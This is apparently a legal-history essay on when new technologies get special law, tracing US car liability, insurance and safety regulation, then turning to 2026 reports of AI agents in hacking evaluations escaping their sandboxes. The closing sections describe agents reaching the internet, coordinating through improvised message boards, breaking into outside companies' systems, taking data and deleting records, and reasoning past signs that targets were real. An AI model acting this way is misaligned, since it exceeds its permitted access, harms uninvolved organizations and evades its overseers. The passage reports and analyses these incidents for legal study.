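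The Florida judges accepted that a car in a garage was almost harmless, but said that other courts had ignored the danger when somebody drove it. They also criticised the evidence behind the majority view. Xenophon Huddy, whose book on car law was widely cited, had relied on Chicago figures from 1905, when cars caused only five of the 3,482 deaths reported to the coroner. By 1919, cars were killing 420 people a year in the Chicago area, twice as many as the railways.

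The Florida rule made a car's owner pay for harm caused by a borrower's carelessness. It was milder than its name suggests, because Carpenter found that the victim still had to prove the driver negligent, unlike under the strict liability that many states imposed on aircraft owners for damage on the ground. In 1947 the court extended the rule to companies that rented out cars.

Other states reached similar results by different means. Under the family-purpose doctrine, a parent who kept a car for the household had to pay for harm caused by a son or daughter's negligent driving. Courts treated the child as the parent's agent, like an employee making a delivery. This stretched the law of agency, since a teenager driving to a dance is not really doing the parent's business. Tennessee's highest court said in 1918 that doing practical justice mattered more than "some esoteric theory concerning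 the law of principal and agent". New York, California and several other states passed statutes making owners liable for the negligence of anyone who drove their cars with permission.

### Suing the manufacturer

Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick at eight miles an hour when a wheel collapsed and he was hurt. The spokes were made of bad wood, a defect that an ordinary inspection would probably have revealed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company. But MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer, and a careless manufacturer normally owed damages only to its direct customer, unless it made something like poison or explosives.

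Cardozo (1916), writing for New York's highest court in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, held that this exception already extended beyond poisons. Earlier judgments had applied it to a painter's scaffold and a restaurant's coffee urn, neither of which is designed to destroy. He concluded that a manufacturer must take care if its product will almost certainly endanger life when badly made, and if it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. The old rule would have protected only the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car. Cardozo considered precedents "from the days of travel by stage coach" unsuited to modern travel.

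Chief Judge Bartlett dissented, pointing out that the wheel's maker was reputable and had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels, none of which had previously been found to have defective wood. Cardozo answered that Buick was responsible for the finished car and could not skip simple tests of its parts. A federal court had recently reached the opposite conclusion about a Cadillac, but other states gradually adopted Cardozo's approach without waiting for a statute on cars.

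*MacPherson* changed the general law, since its reasoning also applies to a ladder or a lawnmower. It came too late for many early motorists, which fits another of Graham's themes, that early adopters' claims may be hard to identify and win. It also did little for pedestrians. Jain describes a 1909 patent for a fender that would scoop up anyone the car hit, and argues that the law gave manufacturers no reason to fit such devices.

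### Rules for drivers and vehicles

The first special laws on cars mostly governed how people drove. Connecticut set statewide speed limits in 1901. Massachusetts and Missouri began licensing drivers in 1903, but South Dakota did not require a licence until 1954. In 1924 Herbert Hoover, who was also trying to keep order among radio stations, called a national conference on road safety that led to a model traffic code two years later.

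Traffic codes deal with a coordination failure. It hardly matters which side of the road people use, as long as everyone uses the same one. The codes also make negligence easier to prove, because a driver who ran a red light cannot easily claim to have been careful.

Federal rules on vehicles came much later. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the design of General Motors' Corvair and other cars, and the company hired detectives to investigate him. The scandal helped lead to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which let federal officials set safety standards for new cars. The traffic death rate had also risen, from 4.9 per 100 million miles in 1961 to 5.5 in 1966.

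By 2024 the rate was 1.2. The federal standards explain part of the decline, but the rate had already fallen by two-thirds between 1930 and 1961, before they existed. Under the 1966 Act, meeting a federal standard did not by itself exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. The Supreme Court weakened that protection in 2000, when it ruled five to four that a standard giving manufacturers a choice of safety devices preempted a suit over a missing airbag.

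### Drivers who could not pay

Winning a negligence case is little use if the driver has no money. In 1929 only about 27% of American vehicles had liability insurance. A committee of lawyers and judges at Columbia University, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, studied some 8,800 accidents and published its report in 1932. Its director reproduced the main results four years later (Lewis, in *The Merits of the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan*):

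| Injury | Victims paid something, driver insured | Victims paid something, driver uninsured | Losses fully covered, driver insured | Losses fully covered, driver uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary disability | 86% | 27% | 69% | 11% |
| Permanent disability | 96% | 21% | 63% | 5% |
| Death | 88% | 17% | 77% | 7% |

Even these figures make the system look better than it was, because for deaths the committee counted only medical and funeral bills as losses. A family could lose its main earner and still appear in the table as fully covered. These unpayable losses were each small in scale, but they occurred thousands of times a year.

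Seventeen states had tried to solve the problem by taking drivers off the road if they drove badly or failed to pay. Dougherty's *Review of the Report of the Committee to Study Compensation* reports the committee's estimate that such laws affected fewer than 1% of drivers. Laws that applied only after a driver had failed to pay also did not help that driver's first victim.

Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory from 1927. In Boston and Worcester, insurers paid something in 92% of the 1,749 cases the committee studied. This is better evidence of insurance's effect than the national comparison, because drivers who bought insurance elsewhere tended to have property to protect.

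The Massachusetts law had drawbacks. Lawsuits over car accidents nearly doubled, and a state official set the premiums. Lewis thought they were unfairly low because motorists had far more votes than insurers. In 1929, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Give the Little Car a Break*, legislators considered replacing the law with one like New Hampshire's, which barred drivers from the road after an accident until they had dealt with the damage. Massachusetts kept its law, but no other state required insurance of all motorists until New York did in 1956.

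### The plan to abolish fault

The Columbia committee wanted to abandon negligence for injuries on the road. Under its plan, every car owner would have to buy insurance that paid fixed benefits to injured people regardless of who caused the accident, much as employers already paid injured workers. An owner's insurer would pay pedestrians and the owner's passengers. If two cars collided, each owner's insurer would also pay the other driver. The committee expected premiums to be slightly lower than under the Massachusetts law if benefits matched that state's scale for injured workers, and about 50 to 60% higher if they matched New York's more generous scale.

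Sherman, who advised an association of insurance executives, objected in *Grounds for Opposing the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan* that a drunk who ran into a careful driver could collect from the careful driver's insurer. Under the plan, Sherman argued, a robber hurt while fleeing through traffic might draw a pension, perhaps even in prison. Sherman also thought it was a poor analogy to compare accident victims with injured workers, because an employee has a wage to return to, while nobody could easily check whether a housewife had recovered.

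Lewis replied that negligence was already partly a fiction. He argued that many crashes came from a moment's inattention that could happen to anyone, and that insurers usually paid with little regard to fault. The Massachusetts figures support his claim about insurers. But Sherman's examples showed that the plan would pay people whom most voters would not want to help, and the committee could have excluded some of them while keeping the rest of the plan. No state adopted the plan.

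The idea of no-fault car insurance returned after two law professors, Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell, published a more modest plan in 1965. This time part of the industry supported it. Davies notes in *The Minnesota Proposal for No-Fault Auto Insurance* that an association whose members sold 30% of the country's car insurance endorsed a complete no-fault system in 1968. Massachusetts passed the first state no-fault law in 1970. Under a typical no-fault system, a driver's own insurer pays medical bills and lost wages up to a limit, and the driver can sue the other party only for more serious injuries.

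No-fault insurance spread for about six years and then stopped. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes no-fault, counted ten states with mandatory systems in the mid-1990s, after six had repealed theirs. In the other states negligence remained the formal rule, but Gifford (2018) finds in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* that routine insurance settlements came to resemble no-fault.

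### When nobody is driving

Self-driving cars remove the human driver, whose carelessness courts had made central to liability. Britain dealt with this in two statutes. Under the first, passed in 2018, the insurer must normally compensate someone injured by a car that was driving itself, and the victim does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

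Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while an approved system is in control, though they must still take over when properly asked to. A company must instead answer to regulators for the system, which has to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

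American law in 2026 is more fragmented. Federal officials regulate vehicle safety, while the states decide where driverless cars may operate and, mostly through ordinary tort law, who pays after a crash. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. Autopilot only assists a human driver, and the jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver, who had been reaching for his phone.

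Traffic enforcement has needed more adjustment. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a California law has let officers send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

Scholars disagree about whether tort law will be enough for automated vehicles. According to the legal scholarship review site Jotwell, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin argue that these vehicles will eventually need a new system of manufacturer responsibility. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, opposes proposals for Congress to preempt injury claims and thinks their supporters have exaggerated how many lawsuits are coming. According to a column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, courts will probably handle ordinary driverless crashes well enough but struggle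 with kinds of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Negligence generally covers only foreseeable harm, so if a car's software did something its designers could not have anticipated, an injured pedestrian might have no negligence claim against them.

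## What came before each shift, and what did not

Railways, radio, aviation, biotechnology and computer networks all eventually got special law, but a feature they share may not be the cause, because technologies that never got special law may share it too. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows the same problem in research on economic growth. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments kept workers' unions weak, and several scholars who studied only such successes concluded that weak unions helped. Within East Asia, the repression of labour statistically accounted for 56% of the differences in growth. Across the developing world as a whole, it accounted for only 7%, and the relationship turned slightly negative, because slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often.

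Cars provide some of the missing half of the evidence. The table has two rows each for railways and computer networks because lawmakers dealt with two separate problems for each technology.

| Technology | Failure signals present | Trigger | Years from first commercial use to main special statute | What the new regime did | Left to general law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway safety (Britain) | Liability gap | Armagh crash, 1889 | 59 (1830–1889) | Let officials order block signalling and automatic brakes | Damages for injury and death |
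| Railway rates (US) | Hidden risk (of secret prices), authority gap | Wabash ruling, 1886 | 57 (1830–1887) | Made railways publish rates, banned rebates, created a commission | Most contracts and accident claims |
| Radio (US) | Coordination failure, authority gap, conflicting rulings on an earlier special law | Zenith ruling, 1926 | 7 (1920–1927) | Licensed each station for a limited time | Contracts, and wrongs such as defamation |
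| Aviation (Britain and international) | Poor fit (mostly predicted), liability gap, unpayable loss | None | 1 for overflight (1919–1920), 10 for passengers (1919–1929) | Allowed overflight, made owners pay for ground damage, limited payments to passengers | Nuisance from unreasonably low flights |
| Biotechnology (US and Europe) | Authority gap, and a danger nobody could measure | Scientists' warning, 1974 (US); differing national laws (Europe) | No special federal statute in the US; 8 in Europe (1982–1990) | US: conditions on grants, then older product laws. Europe: official consent before release | Farmers' claims over contaminated crops |
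| Hacking (Britain and US) | Liability gap, poor fit | Prestel ruling, 1988 (Britain); break-ins and a film, 1983 (US) | 11 in Britain (1979–1990), 5 in the US (1979–1984) | Made unauthorized access a crime | Claims over insecure software |
| Online platforms (US) | Conflicting rulings | Prodigy ruling, 1995 | 17 (1979–1996) | Barred most lawsuits over users' posts | Lawsuits against the users themselves |
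| Cars (US) | Unpayable loss, coordination failure, conflicting rulings, later hidden risk | General Motors scandal, 1966 | 70 (1896–1966) | Set safety standards for new cars | Who pays for most crashes |

The starting dates are debatable. The table dates radio from the first regular broadcasts, although companies had already been selling wireless service to ships for two decades. It dates biotechnology from 1982, when the first engineered drug, human insulin, went on sale. But on any reasonable dates, the delays bear little relation to the harm. Cars killed the most people and had the longest delay before a federal safety law, while American biologists had safety rules six years before the insulin went on sale.

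### Testing the seven signals

A signal that helps explain special law should appear before the law does, be absent or weaker for cars, and explain something that a rival theory does not.

Authority gaps came before the federal laws on railway rates and radio. There was hardly any such gap for cars, because a crash happens in one place, where a state's police, courts and legislature have power over everyone involved. But an authority gap may explain only which government acted, since Britain's Parliament passed special railway laws even though it could always regulate a whole railway. In biotechnology, federal officials described an authority gap in 1977, but Congress did nothing about it.

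Liability gaps preceded the hacking laws and the American statute for injured railway workers. Cars had one too, until judges changed the general law to let drivers sue careless manufacturers. A criminal court could not close the hacking gap without punishing people for acts that had been legal. For railway workers, judges could have dropped the fellow-servant rule, but they had made it themselves and wanted to keep it. A liability gap therefore seems to lead to special law mainly when courts cannot or will not fill it. Even then a general statute may be enough, as it was for the families of people killed on British railways.

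Cars provide the best evidence about hidden risk. For decades, juries could judge most crashes by what witnesses had seen a driver do. In the 1960s attention turned to dangers in the design of cars, which their makers understood far better than any witness. A Senate committee found "disturbing evidence" that the industry habitually put styling ahead of safe design, according to The Long and Short's *What Ralph Nader taught us about car safety*. The federal safety law followed in 1966. So the same technology, under much the same negligence law, got a special regime once the hidden facts came out. But the design problems were much older than the law, and any count of hidden risks leaves out those that firms concealed successfully.

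Coordination failure led to a licensing system only for radio. American radio stations far outnumbered the channels, so any rule would force some stations to share hours or go off the air. Drivers also had to coordinate, but a traffic code could solve the problem because keeping to one side of the road burdens nobody much. Trains can obstruct one another too, but a single company usually ran the line and could give orders to everyone on it.

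The evidence that unpayable losses preceded these shifts is weaker. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls people or firms "judgment proof" when they cannot pay all they legally owe. Many American motorists were judgment proof, but lawmakers mostly kept negligence law and tried to make drivers able to pay. Gifford reports that by 1935, 29 American jurisdictions required motorists to buy insurance or prove that they had enough money. Airlines feared ruin before the Warsaw treaty, but the treaty limited what victims could collect, so it protected the airlines more directly than the people they might injure. Nuclear power, where one accident can cost more than any company owns, would be a better test.

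Poor fit and conflicting rulings are too common to explain much about the shifts. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, gives two railway examples of poor fit. Carriers had to deliver goods to the customer's own premises, which trains could not do. Property law also treated a right to cross someone's land as personal unless its holder owned land nearby, which made little sense for a railway company. Neither problem had much to do with the laws of 1887 and 1889. Rulings conflicted over cars too. Someone injured by the driver of a borrowed car could sue its owner in Florida but not in Georgia, and Congress let the difference stand. Bennett Moses, however, thinks legal problems caused by new technology are "relatively rare and quite specific".

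### Why the death toll was not enough

In 1929, cars caused 29% of accidental deaths in the United States and railways 7%. Gifford's theory helps explain why negligence law survived this. He attributes changes in liability law to how often a technology injures people, how badly it injures them, how hard their claims are to prove, and how useful people think the technology is. More injuries can push lawmakers either way, because they increase both the demand for compensation and the cost of an activity that people value. By the end of the 1920s, half of American households owned a car, so many of the voters who might have demanded stricter liability would also have had to pay for it.

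Road deaths also came one or two at a time. The Armagh crash killed 80 people at once, and Parliament passed a law 79 days later. More people than that died on American roads on an average day in 1930, but no comparable law followed for 36 years.

Car accident claims often cost a lot to prove relative to the amount claimed, so insurers settled them by rules of thumb, such as paying three times the medical bills. This probably reduced the pressure for a new system, because most people with provable losses got something without a trial.

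### Court rulings and disasters

Court rulings triggered special law about as often as disasters did. Rulings prompted the Interstate Commerce Act, the Radio Act of 1927, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and Section 230. The Armagh crash prompted Britain's brake law, the sinking of the *Titanic* helped to bring about the first American radio licences, and the ILOVEYOU virus prompted the Philippine Congress to pass a hacking law. A scandal triggered special law for cars. Daugherty recounts on History.com that senators publicly rebuked General Motors' executives after the company's detectives investigated Ralph Nader, and that all the network news programmes covered him that evening.

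Most of these events led to change quickly because somebody had already prepared the remedy. The Interstate Commerce Act came less than four months after the Wabash ruling, but the first version of the bill was eight years old. The Philippine bill had waited four years, and British inspectors had been recommending better brakes for even longer. Section 230 seems to be an exception, since its sponsors drafted it in response to the Prodigy ruling.

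A court ruling is usually better evidence of a gap in the law than a disaster is. The deaths at Armagh proved that the brakes were dangerous, but not that the courts had no remedy. The Wabash ruling settled that the states lacked power over interstate rates. A single trial judge may be wrong, however, as the judges in the Zenith and Prodigy cases may have been.

### Did the industries want regulation?

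In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, although governments sometimes impose it on them. This explanation does not require general law to have failed. Firms can use the state's power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. An industry with enough influence will usually choose limits on new competitors over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts more firms to share it. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. The public may lose more than the industry gains, but each voter loses too little to make campaigning against the regulation worthwhile.

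Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to have stricter limits where the average rail journey was short, which is where trucks competed most with trains. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, object that the pattern might also reflect the public interest. States with long rail journeys may have been less densely populated, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer people.

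Radio fits Stigler's theory best. He thought certificates of "convenience and necessity" kept out competitors far more effectively than anything firms could do for themselves, and the broadcasters' trade association had asked for licences on that basis in 1925. The Warsaw limit also helped an industry, though it worked more like a subsidy from passengers. Section 230 protected online services but made it easier for small newcomers to enter the market, so it does not fit his prediction about entry. In biotechnology, universities and microbiologists used their influence to prevent a statute.

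Cars fit the theory badly. In *NHTSA's Past and Potential*, Nader (2006) recalls battles with the car companies in both houses of Congress. Mashaw and Harfst report in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that Congress passed the 1966 Act unanimously and that the industry then fiercely resisted its rules. The new regulator lost six of the ten lawsuits over those rules between 1968 and 1978.

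Stigler's theory explains the contents of some of these laws better than their timing. An industry can nearly always gain from protection, so the desire for it cannot explain why the railway law came in 1887 or the radio law in 1927. A milder version of the theory fits more of the cases. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms, which can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones. Such a rule could also have addressed a real failure of general law.

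### Was it panic?

Dickinson attributes much technology law to moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for intense public fear of a supposed threat to society, often amplified by the media. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile crime, a Senate subcommittee held hearings, and publishers adopted a strict code to avoid legislation.

If panic were the main cause, fear should produce special law even where the older law works. The alarm over engineered bacteria in 1976 and 1977 was intense, yet Congress passed no law in response. *WarGames* probably hurried the first federal hacking law, but American prosecutors had been struggling to apply theft law since the 1970s. Panic doesn't explain the Warsaw Convention, which the US Senate approved without a debate. Dickinson's theory works better for books, films and comics, where people feared the content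 itself.

The politics of the period is a stronger competing explanation, at least for cars. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) attributes the rise of American regulation to industrialization, market concentration and repeated economic crises. Mashaw and Harfst connect the 1966 Act with the social reforms of the Johnson years and the confidence that came from the space race. Driving was nearly three times as deadly per mile in 1930 as in 1966, so the danger alone cannot explain why the Act passed when it did.

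### How far the comparison can go

Six technologies is a small sample, and most of the laws are American or British. Authority gaps may look common partly because the United States divides power between the states and the federal government. Cars, the one contrasting case, show that a signal can be present for decades without producing a special liability regime, but they cannot show that any signal is necessary for one.

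The signals were named in hindsight. It is easy to find an authority gap in radio once we know that Congress created a radio commission. Geddes recommends choosing cases at random when there are too many to study. For technologies, that would mean including sewing machines and photocopiers. Someone who did not know the outcome would also have to look for the signals in records from before any special law.

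Whether cars are a contrasting case depends on what counts as special law. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias, observes that arguments about such bias sometimes get stuck on how to define the outcome. Connecticut had statewide speed limits for cars in 1901, and those were certainly special law. Cars are an exception only in the rules on who pays for crashes and, until 1966, on how manufacturers had to build them.

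### Whether special law was needed, and whether it worked

The fact that a special law was passed does not prove it was needed. Shavell suggests that society chooses between liability and regulation in a broadly rational way, because heavily regulated activities tend to be those where lawsuits work badly. The railway and radio cases fit this pattern less neatly. After Farwell lost his case, American railway workers waited 66 years for a federal law that lasted. Congress replaced Judge Wilson's way of protecting radio stations after three months, before anyone could tell whether it would work for a whole city.

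A needed law can still achieve little at first, as the Interstate Commerce Act did. The coupler law has a better record, because the deaths it was meant to prevent became rarer.

The evidence on the car safety law is mixed. Death rates fell greatly after 1966, but Mashaw and Harfst report that the regulator's own research suggests much of the fall would have happened anyway. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely turned from writing safety standards to recalling defective cars, although a later federal survey attributed only 2.4% of crashes to the vehicle. Mashaw and Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* attributes this change to the legal environment rather than industry pressure. These two explanations are hard to separate because businesses affected by the agency's rules, including Chrysler and the tyre company B.F. Goodrich, brought the lawsuits that it lost.

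Congress also weakened the regime. Some 1974 models had an interlock that kept the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts, and motorists hated it. Supporters estimated that the interlock might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress barred the regulator from requiring it. The agency's record is therefore poor evidence of what stricter standards could have achieved.

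## AI agents that broke into computers, and the law of hacking

Lawmakers wrote the hacking statutes of the 1980s and 1990s for people who mean to break in. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each reported that its AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers without being told to attack them.

Most of the known intrusions happened during tests. Companies measure how dangerous a model could be by giving it hacking exercises on computers reserved for the purpose. The model usually runs without the safeguards the company adds for customers. The agents were supposed to stay within these exercises.

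### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on those 198 tasks got around the controls meant to isolate them, reached the internet and looked for the answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

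OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they left messages for one another on its internal systems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. Some agents also copied private test material into a public dataset. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said they also used four accounts on other companies' services.

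Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own. The agents entered its main systems on 11 July and it shut them out on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, by which time the agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected this activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day and admitted its part on 21 July.

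None of this helped the agents in the test. Most of them already had the right answer, but they had read that the test also checked how an agent found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, so they repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such warnings. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Those dates cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the weeks when employees saw the warnings, which matter more for establishing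 what the company knew.

More cases came out in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board and that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. Late that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also reached an Australian government health website and behaved unusually on US government systems (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*).

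### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the three organizations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

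All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside firm, Irregular. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake meant that it did. They also did not specify which systems were off limits.

| Claude model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organizations' systems after trying and failing to end the task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
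| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized the company as real, treated it as part of the exercise and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library, where 15 real systems installed it, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated and continued |
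| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

At first Anthropic blamed the faulty setup more than the models, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 incident from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. The internal model's decision to stop may also have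 been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) reports that a Meta model also reached outside systems during tests run by Irregular. In September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that its model had entered real systems during tests. A configuration mistake cannot explain every case. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

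### Access and authorization

On 30 September Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee to take any of the long reports on OpenAI's incidents and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result "would read like a criminal indictment" that contained the defendant's own confession (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The substitution matters because an American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit, but an AI agent is not an employee or any other kind of legal person.

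The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has been the main American hacking law since the 1980s. Its most relevant crime is getting information through unauthorized access. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and obtained information.

Hugging Face's servers were plainly accessed, and the agents took information. The harder question is who accessed the servers. The CFAA applies to people and organizations, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the agents' commands were OpenAI's. There is some basis for this, because OpenAI built the agents, started them and ran them on its own computers, and a burglar who uses a remote-controlled machine to break in has still broken in.

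Lack of authorization is also fairly easy to show for Hugging Face. The agents used login details that other people had left exposed online, but finding login details does not give anyone permission to use them. In the terms of *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling on the Act, the gate was down, meaning that the agents were not entitled to access the system.

Some of the other cases would be weaker. Under the 2022 appeals court ruling on websites open to everyone, an agent that reads a public page on a government website has probably bypassed no access restriction. If anyone could edit the German wiki, leaving messages there may have been a nuisance but not a crime. The case would be stronger if an agent tried to get past a login page.

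### Whose intent?

A person can be guilty of hacking without foreseeing everything his program will do. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled many more computers than he had expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. No OpenAI employee is known to have meant the company's agents to enter Hugging Face's computers, and the company says "no human directed" the agents' actions.

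In one passage of its reasoning, an agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then went on to consider the goal. If an employee had written this, it would be excellent evidence for a prosecutor. But criminal intent has to be found in people, and a company's intent in the people who work for it. The note does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

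The companies told the agents to break into test systems, which the companies were allowed to attack. A prosecutor might argue instead that this instruction shows an intent to hack, but the hacking they intended was lawful. Similarly, an archer who aims at a target on his own land and hits a passer-by may have been careless or even reckless, but he did not intend to do anything unlawful.

Proving recklessness would not be enough either. The CFAA punishes reckless damage only when the person who caused it broke in intentionally. The Justice Department also tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the accused knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Britain's Computer Misuse Act also requires intent and knowledge, so it would raise a similar difficulty.

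Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the current statute. That view is persuasive for the Hugging Face attack. He also doubted that amending the statute would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. This is less persuasive, since Congress could, without mentioning AI, punish anyone who recklessly runs a program that breaks into computers.

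Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks the companies' position is getting weaker. Kajunju argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it had not known what its agents might do.

Kajunju's argument resembles an old tort rule that an owner who knew his dog was inclined to bite had to pay for the next bite, however carefully he kept the animal. But that rule is about compensation. Knowing that a dog may bite again is different from setting it on someone, and knowing that an agent sometimes breaks into computers is likewise different from knowing that it is breaking into one now.

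Repeated incidents make it harder to believe a company that says it did not know the risk, and some companies have measured that risk. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models misbehaved in such tests about 30% of the time. A company that ran such a model on the same kind of exercise without checking whether the model could reach the internet could hardly claim to be surprised by the result. A court might treat a deliberate refusal to check as equivalent to knowledge, but that would not cover a company that checked badly.

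The timing also limits Kajunju's argument. The attack on Hugging Face came before any company had publicly admitted a similar one, although OpenAI had its own warnings from May. Mills dates the intrusion into the Australian website to around September, which would put it after OpenAI's admission. But the company also disclosed the intrusion around then, so the agents may have got in earlier.

According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm told the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws. He did not argue that OpenAI was guilty under current law. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability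 push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. His warning is plausible for criminal law but too sweeping for civil law, where carelessness can be enough for liability.

The gap in criminal liability is therefore different from the one in the Prestel case, where the intruders acted deliberately but no offence covered what they did. At Hugging Face, a suitable offence existed, but apparently nobody had the guilty state of mind it requires.

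### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill to make those who build and run AI agents liable for hacking (Targeted News Service). The bill would amend the CFAA in three ways, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

The clause on operators, meaning those who run an agent, creates both criminal and civil liability. Mills describes it as making an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. In 葉's version, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause the harm.

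This difference could decide a case. OpenAI knew that it was running agents in July, so the prosecutor would have a fairly easy task on Mills's reading. On 葉's reading, the prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI knew what the agents were going to do, which is close to the problem the senators are trying to solve. On either reading, "recklessly" seems to describe the agent, and a court would have to decide what recklessness means in software. On 29 September, the day before the hearing, Hawley said the bill would make users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. That description applies recklessness to the user rather than the agent.

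A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. This knowledge test would remove most of the argument about intent. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how well its models could hack, so it could not deny knowing that they might be able to. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, and its failure to follow up on the May warnings would count against it.

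The words "had reason to know" also prevent a developer from protecting itself by not testing its models, as it could if only actual knowledge counted. But the clause would allow criminal punishment for what looks like ordinary negligence, which is usually not enough for a serious crime. Murphy has said executives could go to prison. A jury might reasonably hesitate to imprison an engineer for a configuration mistake that a civil court would call careless.

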